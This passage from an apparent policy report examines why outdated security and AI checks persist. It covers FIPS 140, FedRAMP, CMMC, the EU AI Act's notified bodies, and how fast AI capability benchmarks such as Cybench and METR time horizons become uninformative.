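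A faster switch would have left agencies with little to buy. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* counted only 19 modules validated under the new edition by February 2024. NIST then offered provisional validation to modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. A standard-setter can therefore write a better check and set an end date for the old one, but still have to wait because it has too few people to carry out the new one.

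Patches cause a more serious problem, because a certificate covers a particular version of a module. If researchers find a flaw in a validated module and its maker fixes it within a week, the validated version is known to be unsafe, but the safe version has no certificate. An agency that installs the fix may break the rule, and one that waits for a new certificate leaves the flaw unfixed. NIST has a shorter procedure for repairs of known flaws, and the federal programme that approves cloud services has let providers use patched modules since 2025. These exceptions reduce the problem, but an official who fears criticism for using an uncertified product may still prefer to wait.

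Laboratories earn fees from retesting, but the available evidence suggests that they are not defending the arrangement. NIST (2026) published a draft plan to automate the submission and review of test evidence, and two employees of the testing laboratory atsec were among the contributors. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* promotes the same project. Faster reviews should benefit laboratories, because a company that can get a certificate in weeks has more reason to pay for the next test. The laboratories might respond differently if NIST proposed to let companies test their own modules without a laboratory.

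### Cloud security: the assessors meet a reform

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for federal agencies. Under its older process, Rev5, a cloud provider documents hundreds of security controls, and an accredited private firm, known as a third-party assessment organisation (3PAO), assesses them. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a replacement called 20x. Latham & Watkins' *GSA Announces Initiative to Revamp FedRAMP* (2025) reports that FedRAMP aimed to automate validation of at least 80% of the controls and approve services in weeks instead of years. FedRAMP's *Industry Engagement Kit* (2025) described providers sending automated attestations directly to FedRAMP and did not mention assessors.

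Unlike a change to one password rule, this reform threatened the assessors' whole product. Two large assessment firms responded in public. Schellman's *FedRAMP at a Crossroads* (2025), published two weeks before the announcement, when rumours were already circulating, argued for keeping third-party validation. It also suggested making assessors responsible for quality assurance, which would remove the need for FedRAMP's own review. The firm was asking the government to keep the check and reduce its oversight of those who perform it. But Schellman also supported automation, admitted that some assessors did poor work, and suggested reforming their accreditation or having them review one another. It said it did not want its message taken as self-serving.

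Coalfire, another assessor, was more hostile. Two days after the announcement, Laughton (2025), in *FedRAMP 20X*, advised cloud providers to stay with Rev5 and said that if she were an agency official, she would choose an assessor's validation over a provider's automated checks "all day long". She asked some good questions, such as who would be to blame if an automated check failed and how an agency could validate the validation. Her claim that there had never been a breach under the old process was less convincing, because in 2023 hackers read email at the State and Commerce Departments by breaking into Microsoft's cloud service.

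In *FedRAMP 20X* (Shnider, 2025), Coalfire also proposed that the official marketplace add a new label, "3PAO Recommended", for services that an assessor had found to meet the requirements. An assessor's favourable opinion would have helped a service reach customers before any agency had approved it.

Other assessors were milder. A-LIGN defended the profession by listing the standards and audits that assessors already face, while Linford & Co conceded that the old process in many ways deserved its reputation for being costly and complex. In its launch announcement, GSA, the agency that houses FedRAMP, quoted an unnamed assessor who called 20x "a step in the right direction".

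Assessors were still required, but they lost some of their authority. Each of the 26 cloud providers in the first pilot had to have an assessor validate its approach, according to FedRAMP (2025). FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard* then proposed that providers of services at the "Moderate" level, the most widely used, would check their computer systems automatically at least every three days. An assessor, or FedRAMP itself, would examine those checks at least every nine months, usually looking only at what had changed significantly. Assessors would no longer be able to rely on screenshots as evidence, except to test the process that produced them.

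The draft also barred assessors from giving an overall recommendation, the opposite of what Coalfire had wanted. FedRAMP would decide from the individual findings. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Assessment* reports that officials made the same point in May 2026, saying that the provider is responsible for the truth of what it submits and that the assessor verifies the submission but does not certify it.

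Yet the assessors' market became more exclusive in one respect. FedRAMP used to let an agency that sponsored a cloud service choose an assessment organisation outside the recognised list. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* now states that the programme accepts independent assessments only from firms it recognises. It says the programme relies on such firms because cloud providers pay them, which saves public money. That reason would be sufficient even if no assessor had commented, so it is difficult to say what their comments contributed.

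Assessors had more success in avoiding oversight of their prices, with help from their clients. A federal law requires FedRAMP to review the cost of independent assessments regularly, so in January 2026 its *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed that providers report what they paid, with a signed confirmation from the assessor. Thirty commenters sent 48 comments, and the main objection was that the government should not collect private prices. In its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), FedRAMP dropped the plan and accepted that it would have to rely on limited public information.

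A week later FedRAMP also dropped a proposal to list prices on its marketplace. Nearly all the industry commenters had objected, while nearly all the agencies had welcomed the idea, according to FedRAMP (2026). The programme still introduced a minimum number of assessments that a firm must complete to stay on the recognised list, but lowered it from the proposed three every two years to two. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0025 Retrospective on the Public Comment Process* (2026) describes cost reporting as an unusual case in which public comment overrode the purpose of a proposal. The programme did not report how many of the 30 commenters on costs were assessors, and cloud providers had their own reasons to keep prices private. Whoever was responsible, the lack of listed prices will make it harder to find out whether automation has made assessments cheaper.

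In an earlier case, assessors asked for relief on their own. They told FedRAMP at a meeting that training junior staff cost too much, and FedRAMP complained at the same meeting that assessors kept submitting inaccurate or incomplete work. FedRAMP then proposed to cut each assessor's yearly training from 32 hours to 24 and to stop requiring professional certificates for junior staff. The proposal would also have required penetration testers, for the first time, to pass a practical exam.

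The clearest example of an outdated check in FedRAMP comes from its old process, Rev5, which set many details of its controls, such as how often a provider had to carry out a task. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) traces most of these values to standards that the defence and homeland security departments had agreed before the government used commercial cloud services. Providers treated the minimum as a target. If a rule required a task every 30 days, they promised the government 30 days, even when they did it daily for other customers. FedRAMP also found that some of its extra guidance made modern systems less secure.

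The programme decided in June 2026 to remove nearly all of this guidance and most of the fixed values, and to stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. No assessor appears to have defended the old values. They lasted because the government had copied them from its own systems and did not revisit them until it redesigned the whole programme.

### Defence contractors: from self-assessment to certification

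The Defense Department has done the opposite and created a market for assessors. Since the end of 2017, it has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST publication SP 800-171. Contractors assessed their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. The outdated check here was self-assessment, and assessment firms stood to gain from replacing it.

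The department published the first version of its answer, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in January 2020. Almost every contractor would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, including those that held only basic contract information. After more than 850 public comments on its interim rule, the department announced a smaller programme in November 2021, partly to reduce costs for small businesses. Contractors with only basic information would assess themselves every year. Most of those with more sensitive information would still need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors would examine the few doing the most sensitive work.

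The department estimated in 2024 that about 139,000 companies could now assess themselves at the lowest level and about 77,000 would need a private assessor. The assessors lost most of the clients they had expected but kept those with the most sensitive information to protect. European accountants also lost most of their expected clients when the EU cut back sustainability reporting.

The remaining market is large. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, compared with about $37,000 and $49,000 for assessing themselves against the same requirements. Outside assessments for 77,000 companies would therefore cost more than $8 billion every three years. The assessors will receive only part of this, because the estimates include the companies' own staff time and outside help. The estimates exclude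 the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which contractors already had to meet.

An assessor checks each requirement and is not allowed to act as the company's consultant as well. A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 points can receive a conditional certificate if it meets certain essential requirements, and then has 180 days to fix the rest. CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, the department planned to make outside certification a regular condition of new contracts that involve sensitive information, though officials can postpone it in individual contracts. The programme is due to apply in full two years later.

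The date for regular outside certification therefore came seven years after the inspector general's finding. In between, the department had to write two sets of regulations and redesign the programme, and contractors had objected to the cost. Assessors wanted the change but could not make it happen quickly.

CMMC may yet end up with an outdated check. Its rules cite the second revision of SP 800-171, from 2020. NIST published a third in May 2024, but just before that the department told contractors to keep using the second. Contractors had spent years preparing for the second revision, and assessors had trained on it, so both had reasons to welcome the decision. NIST considers the third revision better, but it has not found that the second no longer protects information. The department will have to amend its rules before assessors can certify anyone against the third revision, and by then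 thousands of companies will hold certificates based on the second.

### Who was responsible

| What survived | Main cause | Part played by sellers of the check | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day password changes | The PCI Council kept the rule and extended it; elsewhere, habit and ignorance of NIST's advice | No sign that they defended it | Strong on the council, weaker on habit |
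| FIPS 140-2 certificates | Too few government reviewers to validate replacements quickly | Some helped to speed up reviews | Strong |
| Certificates that do not cover patched modules | The legal duty to use validated products, and officials' caution | They earn fees from retesting, but there is no sign of resistance | Strong on the duty, weak on caution |
| Old control values in FedRAMP | Officials copied them from older government standards | No sign that they defended them | Fairly strong, from FedRAMP's own account |
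| Self-assessment by defence contractors | Slow rule-making and contractors' objections to cost | They stood to gain from ending it | Moderate |

Buyers mostly enforced what a standard-setter had written. Card companies are a partial exception because they founded the council whose standard they enforce. Insurers do not appear to have been the main cause in any of these cases, but they leave few public records.

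Lock-in was common, but none of these cases is a proven example of entrenchment. One reason is that the outdated item was usually a small part of a large job. An assessor who checks hundreds of controls loses almost nothing when a standard-setter deletes one, so the assessor has no reason to defend it. But the assessor also has little reason to ask for its removal, even after seeing at dozens of clients that it does no good. The people who know most about a useless requirement may therefore say nothing about it for years.

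Assessors spoke up when FedRAMP seemed ready to do without them. They defended independent validation in general, which nobody without a stake in it has found to be outdated, and hardly mentioned particular controls. If an AI law required a yearly audit but left its contents open, auditors would probably also defend the audit and care little about which tests it included. If the law instead required a single named test, any firms that sold only that test would have as much reason to defend it as Coalfire had to defend its assessments.

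## What audit and testing firms have asked for in AI rules

Most AI assurance providers have no compulsory check to defend yet, but European product-testing companies do. The EU's AI Act gave them a role in approving certain AI products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change it. The testing companies objected in writing, while manufacturers asked for much bigger changes. The EU adopted its final text in July 2026, so we can compare what each side requested with what it got. American accountants have also asked for a role in AI rules, although the US has no federal AI audit requirement for them to protect.

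### Who checks the AI inside a product

Under the act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that another EU law requires an outside assessor to check, or a safety component of one. The act lists these product laws in an annex with two sections. Section A originally had twelve, covering machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment and other goods. For these products the AI Act applies directly, and a notified body that assesses the product must also assess the AI. Section B covers cars, aircraft and some other products, for which the act's requirements have little effect until the EU writes them into the law for that product. Moving a law from Section A to Section B can therefore take work away from notified bodies, or make that work depend on rules that have not been written yet.

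Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-rays. It trained the software on one set of images, adjusted it with a second and measured its accuracy on a third. The original act let the notified body examine all three sets. An assessor who looked only at the paperwork might never learn that almost all the images came from one type of scanner. If the company's own tests did not satisfy the notified body, the notified body had to run further tests itself. If the training data fell short of the act's requirements, the company had to retrain the software before applying again.

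The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to make the act easier to apply. For Section A products, it left out the references to these data checks. Notified bodies would still have assessed a company's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products). But according to a position paper by BSI (2026), they could no longer have reviewed or tested the data.

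### BSI's five requests

BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification around the world and runs a notified body in the Netherlands. Its first request was to restore the data checks, arguing that without them, bias, gaps and inappropriate use of data could go undetected in products that affect people's health and safety.

BSI also asked the EU to leave the annex unchanged. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to move the Section A laws to Section B, and BSI warned that this would fragment the rules and create legal uncertainty. Its stated objections also included a smaller role for notified bodies.

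The third request concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Commission wanted its AI Office to supervise certain systems built on general-purpose models, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office would arrange any outside assessment these systems needed before sale, and "may entrust" the work to a notified body. BSI wanted outside assessment to be "a core part of GPAI oversight", with notified bodies doing the technical work while the office coordinated and enforced. It said the office was still being set up and could become a bottleneck. That concern is plausible, but BSI's proposal would also give the paid work to companies like BSI.

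Fourth, BSI wanted an easier route to its own approval. A notified body for medical devices needs a further designation to assess AI under the act. BSI asked authorities to treat this as an extension of the existing designation, accept the earlier evidence of independence and integrity, and examine only what was new, such as the ability to test data. It also objected to an 18-month deadline for applying, because notified bodies needed time to build up expertise.

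BSI did not ask for automatic approval, however. It noted that authorities had judged whether the staff of medical-device bodies could assess medical devices, but not whether they could assess AI. The point was inconvenient for BSI, which certifies medical devices itself, and raising it makes the paper more credible.

Finally, BSI opposed the Commission's proposal to tie the start of the high-risk rules to standards whose completion date nobody knew. Under the proposal, the rules would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. BSI argued that consumers would wait longer for protection. It also said that it was already investing in AI expertise and procedures, and that prolonged uncertainty could discourage such investment.

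BSI was citing its investment about two years before the first compulsory assessment of AI in a product. This was earlier than expected, since the investment was supposed to give providers a reason to defend a check once the law required it. BSI also wanted fixed dates for its clients' duties and flexible ones for its own designation. These positions are compatible, since a late rule and a hurried assessor can both do harm, but each suited the company.

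### The German testing companies

The TÜV companies inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment in Germany, and DEKRA is a large competitor. Their lobbying is easier to trace than most because Germany has a public register where lobbying organisations describe what they want and file the papers they send to politicians.

TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, set out its aims in a register entry titled *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). They include legal certainty, workable procedures for designating notified bodies, and quickly setting up national testing and supervisory structures. The association also asks for clear rules on testing general-purpose AI, and says that simplification must not reduce protection for consumers, safety and fundamental rights. It sent an 11-page paper to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four ministries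 on 20 February 2026, and an open letter to the same recipients on 11 March.

DEKRA's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes nearly the same aims and attaches the same open letter. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) repeats the association's description word for word and names the association as the one making the requests. The three entries are therefore better evidence of a coordinated campaign than of three companies independently reaching the same view.

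Entries in the register can also come too late to serve as an early warning. DEKRA filed its entry on 29 June, the day the Council of member states approved the law, although it had signed the letter in March. TÜV Rheinland first filed on 18 June, six weeks after the negotiators reached agreement.

*Offener Brief* (2026), an open letter with nine signatories, mainly asks to keep high-risk products directly under the AI Act. It argues that separate AI rules for each type of product would lead to different standards, timetables and testing procedures, and so to more bureaucracy for companies. Where the AI Act and product laws overlap, the signatories prefer clearer guidance on how to apply them together.

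One of the signatories, TÜV AI.Lab, supplied evidence in its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). Five TÜV companies founded the lab in 2023 to develop criteria and methods for testing AI. It checked what each of the twelve Section A laws required of AI and found that eleven contained no requirements specific to AI. The twelfth, on machinery, covered machines that change their own behaviour as they learn and some autonomous mobile machines, but not the more common systems that stop learning before the manufacturer sells them.

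TÜV AI.Lab rejected the argument that product laws already regulate AI well enough. It expected new AI rules for each product to take effect in the early to mid-2030s at the earliest, leaving a gap of five to ten years. The EU's new toy law supports this point, because it refers manufacturers to the AI Act in its preamble instead of setting its own AI requirements.

A law can cover AI without mentioning it, though. The medical-device rules, for example, have general requirements for software design, risk management and performance. The analysis acknowledges these requirements but objects that they do not address dangers particular to AI, such as poor training data. Its count of eleven out of twelve is a good measure of how many laws lack AI-specific rules, but not of how much protection the general rules provide.

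### The manufacturers' complaint about double testing

A day after the testers' letter, 48 business associations published DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). It asked the EU to move products already under safety laws from Section A to Section B, and to quickly pass a separate law postponing the AI Act's deadlines. The signatories included makers of machines, medical equipment and electronics, who would otherwise have to show that their products comply with two sets of rules.

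ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, gives the fullest version of their argument in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*. It insists that manufacturers want one assessment with the same level of protection, not weaker requirements. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine the AI assessment with the ordinary product assessment. But ZVEI argues that the requirements still overlap even if a single body checks them together, and that many notified bodies could not do the combined assessment because they had no AI designation.

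It also points to conflicts between the laws. The AI Act is meant to minimise risk, while medical-device law requires weighing a product's risks against its benefits. A doctor may reasonably accept a device that makes some errors if the alternative is worse. The two laws also differ on what counts as a major change to a product. These conflicts are a better reason to adjust the rules than compliance costs alone, because more testing would not resolve them.

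The cost estimates vary too widely to settle the argument. ZVEI cites Commission figures of up to €319,000 for one high-risk product, and €23,850 to €40,400 for companies that can reuse existing procedures, such as those for managing risk. Makers of medical devices and industrial machines usually have such procedures, so the lower figures may be more realistic for many of ZVEI's members, although ZVEI thinks the true costs are higher.

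ZVEI also estimates the total cost of the current system at €30 billion over five years. Even at €319,000 per product, it would take about 94,000 products to reach that sum, or fewer if yearly running costs are included.

Another estimate, from research cited by DIGITALEUROPE, puts the initial cost for a small or medium-sized company at €600,000, including more than €200,000 for external certification. On those figures, outside assessors such as the testing companies would receive at least a third of the money.

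Manufacturers and testers agreed that there were too few notified bodies. The testing firm BSI wanted it to be easier to designate them, while the manufacturers' association ZVEI wanted fewer compulsory assessments. In some sectors, a manufacturer that follows officially recognised standards may assess its own product, but most of the standards for AI did not exist yet. ZVEI argued that putting AI requirements into the product laws would make self-assessment possible again. The manufacturers therefore wanted to avoid some outside assessments as well as the duplication.

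### What each side got

The testing companies got the data checks they wanted. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the checks to products in Section A again, with the same references to the act that BSI had asked the EU to restore. Notified bodies must also assess the quality management system the act requires, a duty the original provision had not spelled out for these products. Although the regulation was meant to simplify the rules, it gave notified bodies more to examine.

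The negotiators may have restored the data checks because of BSI's paper, or they may have noticed the same gap themselves. The preamble describes the change to this provision as a technical correction and does not explain why the checks came back.

The result on the product laws was closer to a compromise. On 26 March the European Parliament (2026) voted to move all the Section A laws to Section B, as the manufacturers wanted. It tried to limit the resulting gap by treating the AI Act's requirements as essential health and safety requirements under the product laws. According to TÜV AI.Lab, neither the Council nor the Commission shared the Parliament's view that product laws already covered AI well enough. The testing companies therefore had two of the three institutions on their side before the final negotiations.

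The agreement of 7 May moved the machinery law to Section B and left the other eleven laws in Section A. This fits TÜV AI.Lab's analysis, since the machinery law was the only one of the twelve that already had rules about AI, but the industrial importance of machine-building may have mattered more.

The five-to-ten-year gap should not arise for machines if the Commission meets its deadline for adding AI requirements to the machinery law. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other products. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on training data, but the European Parliament and Council did not tell the Commission to copy the procedure by which notified bodies examine that data. Machine makers may therefore have avoided the check that BSI managed to keep for medical devices. Some self-learning safety components will still have to go to a notified body under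 the machinery law.

The TÜV association complained that the agreement's exemption for machinery would create legal uncertainty and more bureaucracy, according to *Trilog-Verhandlungen* (2026). Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, praised the agreement for avoiding double testing but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary.

On general-purpose AI, the final law replaced "may entrust" with "shall entrust", so the Commission must now give these assessments to notified bodies. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table comparing the negotiators' texts, shows a related change in the preamble. The Commission had wanted the power to carry out the assessments itself, but the final wording, which came from the Council, makes it responsible for them instead.

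The provision creates only a small market because few systems qualify. It excludes AI in the products covered by the annex, and outside those products only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently need a notified body. The system must also run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, or belong to a very large platform or search engine. Notified bodies still have no part in evaluating the models behind chatbots. BSI got the guaranteed role it wanted in this small area but did not become a core part of general-purpose AI oversight.

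Under this arrangement, the company still pays the notified body directly, as in the client-pays model, but the Commission chooses the body and can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly. A notified body that wants more of these assignments therefore has to satisfy the Commission, which gives it less reason to be lenient with the company. BSI had asked for transparent criteria for choosing among notified bodies, but the provision does not set any.

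BSI had mixed success on designation. Notified bodies can submit a single application for AI and their existing field, but only where the product law provides for one. BSI had pointed out that some product laws, including the medical devices law, do not. A body designated under several Section A laws now has to apply only once for AI. Existing bodies still have to apply by 28 January 2028.

Until then, they are allowed to assess high-risk AI if authorities have already checked their independence and their staff's competence. But this permission may bring them little compulsory work, because the rules for AI in products begin about six months after that period ends.

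In the end, the EU dropped the link between the starting dates and the standards, as BSI had asked. But it chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Business groups unanimously welcomed the delay, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

Manufacturers also won several changes that could shrink the testers' market. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A lift maker whose AI only shortens waiting times could avoid the high-risk rules. The law also confirms that, if the product law allows self-assessment and the manufacturer has followed standards covering all the relevant requirements, adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer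 to use a notified body. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that the AI Act's overlapping requirements can be limited.

### What American accountants want

In a March 2025 letter to the White House, the AICPA proposed that federal rules incorporate the profession's standards by reference. An agency that did this would not have to write its own rules for how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and report conclusions. Federal law has encouraged agencies to use private standards since the 1990s, so the request was not unusual.

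The request would still favour accountants, who already know the AICPA's standards and whose association would control the next edition. An AI laboratory with better tests might have to learn the accountants' procedures or hire an accounting firm to sign its reports. This request comes closest to reserving the work for certain providers, even if it would not formally exclude anyone.

It could also slow later changes, because an agency that had incorporated the 2025 edition would have to amend its rule before adopting the updates the AICPA proposed in 2026. The harm would probably be limited, because standards for conducting an examination go out of date more slowly than tests of a particular model. Incorporating a fixed list of AI tests would be much riskier.

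California's accountants asked more directly for the work to be reserved for them. Their 2026 briefing, *Building Trust in Emerging Systems*, argues against leaving assurance to less regulated providers, as they had also argued for greenhouse gas reports. They have a point, since accountants can lose their licences for careless work and many AI evaluators face no comparable discipline. But a licence to audit accounts doesn't show that someone can test an AI model. BSI acknowledged a similar problem among medical-device assessors and wanted authorities to examine their AI skills separately, and California could do this for accountants.

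The White House accord has so far allowed its signatories to use either an auditor or an evaluator, so accountants and AI laboratories can both compete for the work.

### The requests by type

The table sorts the requests into the four kinds a provider can make. BSI's request on general-purpose AI has elements of two kinds, because it would extend the use of outside assessment and reserve the technical work for notified bodies.

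| Type | Request | Who asked | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Let notified bodies examine training and test data | BSI | Granted for products still in Section A |
| Keep | Leave all twelve product laws in Section A | BSI, TÜV association, DEKRA, TÜV AI.Lab | Eleven stayed; machinery moved |
| Keep | Avoid open-ended delays | BSI | Fixed dates, but the latest ones proposed |
| Extend and reserve | Make notified bodies a core part of general-purpose AI oversight | BSI | Guaranteed role for a few systems |
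| Lighten | Simplify the designation of existing notified bodies for AI | BSI; the TÜV association asked for workable procedures | Partly granted |
| Reserve | Incorporate the AICPA's standards by reference | AICPA | No federal duty to audit AI yet |
| Reserve | Keep out less regulated providers | California's accountants | State still developing its rules |

The TÜV companies and DEKRA also asked for clear rules on testing general-purpose AI. Such rules could mean more work for them, but the request is too vague to classify.

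Providers' requests seem to depend on whether the law already gives them a role. European notified bodies already had a role and mostly tried to keep it, while American accountants had none and tried to have future rules written around their standards or licences. None asked for the law to name a particular AI test. BSI defended access to data and the power to run tests but did not specify which tests, so a notified body could replace a poor test without waiting for the EU to amend the act.

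### Self-interest and the public interest

Some groups that do not sell product assessments also supported the testing companies' main request. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of algorithms, signed the *Offener Brief*, as did the Open Knowledge Foundation, The Future Society and a university research group in Sweden. ForHumanity, a non-profit that also signed, is a less clear case because it writes criteria for AI audits. Table.Media reports that consumer advocates feared the final agreement would reduce protection.

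In Yandle's terms, these groups could be the Baptists whose moral case helps the bootleggers. But they had their own reasons to oppose the change. If the EU moved the product laws before writing new AI requirements for them, people who use medical devices or toys could lose protection, whether or not testing companies earned fees. Anyone who doubts TÜV AI.Lab's motives can check its central finding by reading the twelve laws.

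The letter supported some of what the testers wanted, but it did not include their requests for easier designation or a larger role in general-purpose AI. Those requests rest mainly on BSI's own arguments, so rule-makers have more reason to look for independent evidence before granting them. The German trade union federation (DGB) agreed with BSI that the original proposal would leave companies uncertain about the law. However, its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* was concerned with workers and also warned of serious intrusions into their rights.

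The TÜV association welcomed the longer deadlines in the final agreement, although they postpone its members' income from compulsory AI work. This is some evidence that it was not simply trying to sell assessments as soon as possible. However, the delay may cost its members little, because it also gives them time to train staff and obtain their designations.

None of the European requests is an example of entrenchment. Notified bodies were defending a data check that no manufacturer had yet been required to undergo, and no organization without a stake in selling the check had found it outdated. ZVEI argued that compulsory outside tests can cause delays without automatically making products safer, but it represents the companies that would pay for the tests and offered no evidence that the data check was useless.

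The evidence shows that testing companies will organise to keep a check before they have earned anything from it, and that they can succeed against a much larger group of clients. Their success depended on support from the Council, though, and the clients still won the exit for machinery. It would be more worrying if the testing companies defended the data check after it had stopped finding faults. The check could stop finding faults if most products came to rely on general-purpose models bought from other companies. A notified body might then examine the small set of images a manufacturer had added but have no access to most of the data that shaped the system.

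## How fast AI safety tests go out of date, and what could keep them in force

The EU's data check might one day stop finding faults, but evaluators already no longer learn much from some AI tests. In cybersecurity, written standards and a shortage of government reviewers kept outdated checks in force even when no provider defended them. Some of these conditions also exist in AI, where tests go out of date much faster than a password rule.

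### Three ways a test expires

A test stops being informative when every model passes it or every model fails it. It can also still rank models when its scores are no longer related to real harm. Sometimes the test is still sound, but the developer has since changed the system, so the result applies to a version that people no longer use.

Scores on some hacking tests reached the maximum in early 2026. One of these tests, Cybench, is a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on it when allowed 30 attempts at each challenge, and concluded that its current tests could no longer track progress in hacking. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 35 of the challenges, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. The company judged Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" and said that work on real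 software was a better measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists five hacking tests, two of them new, and omits Cybench.

No law required Cybench, so Anthropic could drop it without permission. A high score is a warning that the model is good at hacking, but once every strong model scores 100%, the test cannot show which is the most dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this problem confused early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum, although Mythos was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

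A developer can also give up on a test too early. Anthropic said in February that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its hacking tests, but the model scored only 66% on one of them, CyberGym. Mythos Preview scored 83% two months later, so CyberGym was still measuring progress.

A test that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model passes. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On the same standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets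 Dumb* (2026). In eight months, the test went from too hard to informative, and some way toward too easy. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, not safety, but a safety test could follow the same course.

Tests of dangerous biology may no longer measure the danger, if they ever did. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models now clearly beat experts on most public multiple-choice tests in this field. But one such test was designed mainly to help models "unlearn" hazardous information, and may not have been meant to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a set of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to experts in a trial, who made a slightly larger number of critical errors with it. The differences in the trial may be due to chance, but a regulator who saw only the task scores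 would have concluded that the danger had grown.

A test result can go out of date even if nobody has retrained the model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance on one automated test when Anthropic gave it experimental software. In other cases the model changes. Epoch AI found that some published tests of Mythos Preview had used an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

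These problems need different responses. Harder questions help when scores have reached the ceiling, but not when the questions are the wrong ones. When a system has changed, rerunning the same test may be enough. A law that required developers to repeat a fixed test every year would therefore address changed systems but not the other two problems.

### How fast models are changing

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

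METR has had to keep replacing its own test. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR added longer tasks in January, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the enlarged test was already nearly saturated by early March. The test put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval extends from four months of progress below the central estimate to nine months above it.

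Replacing such a test also costs more as models improve, because someone has to time people on longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. At the same hourly rate, tasks ten times as long would cost more than $10 million. AI has not yet made writing the tasks cheaper. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

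Developers that run out of tests may rely on judgement instead. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough that tests alone could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job with the software available or expected soon. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* identifies the survey as the main basis for Anthropic's conclusion. The employees may well have been right, but an outside auditor can repeat a test much more easily than verify an impression, so dropping an outdated test can leave outsiders with less to check.

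### What a yearly review would miss

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. That is about a tenfold increase in one year (3.33 doublings) and a 1,024-fold increase in three years (ten doublings). The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, close to the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025.

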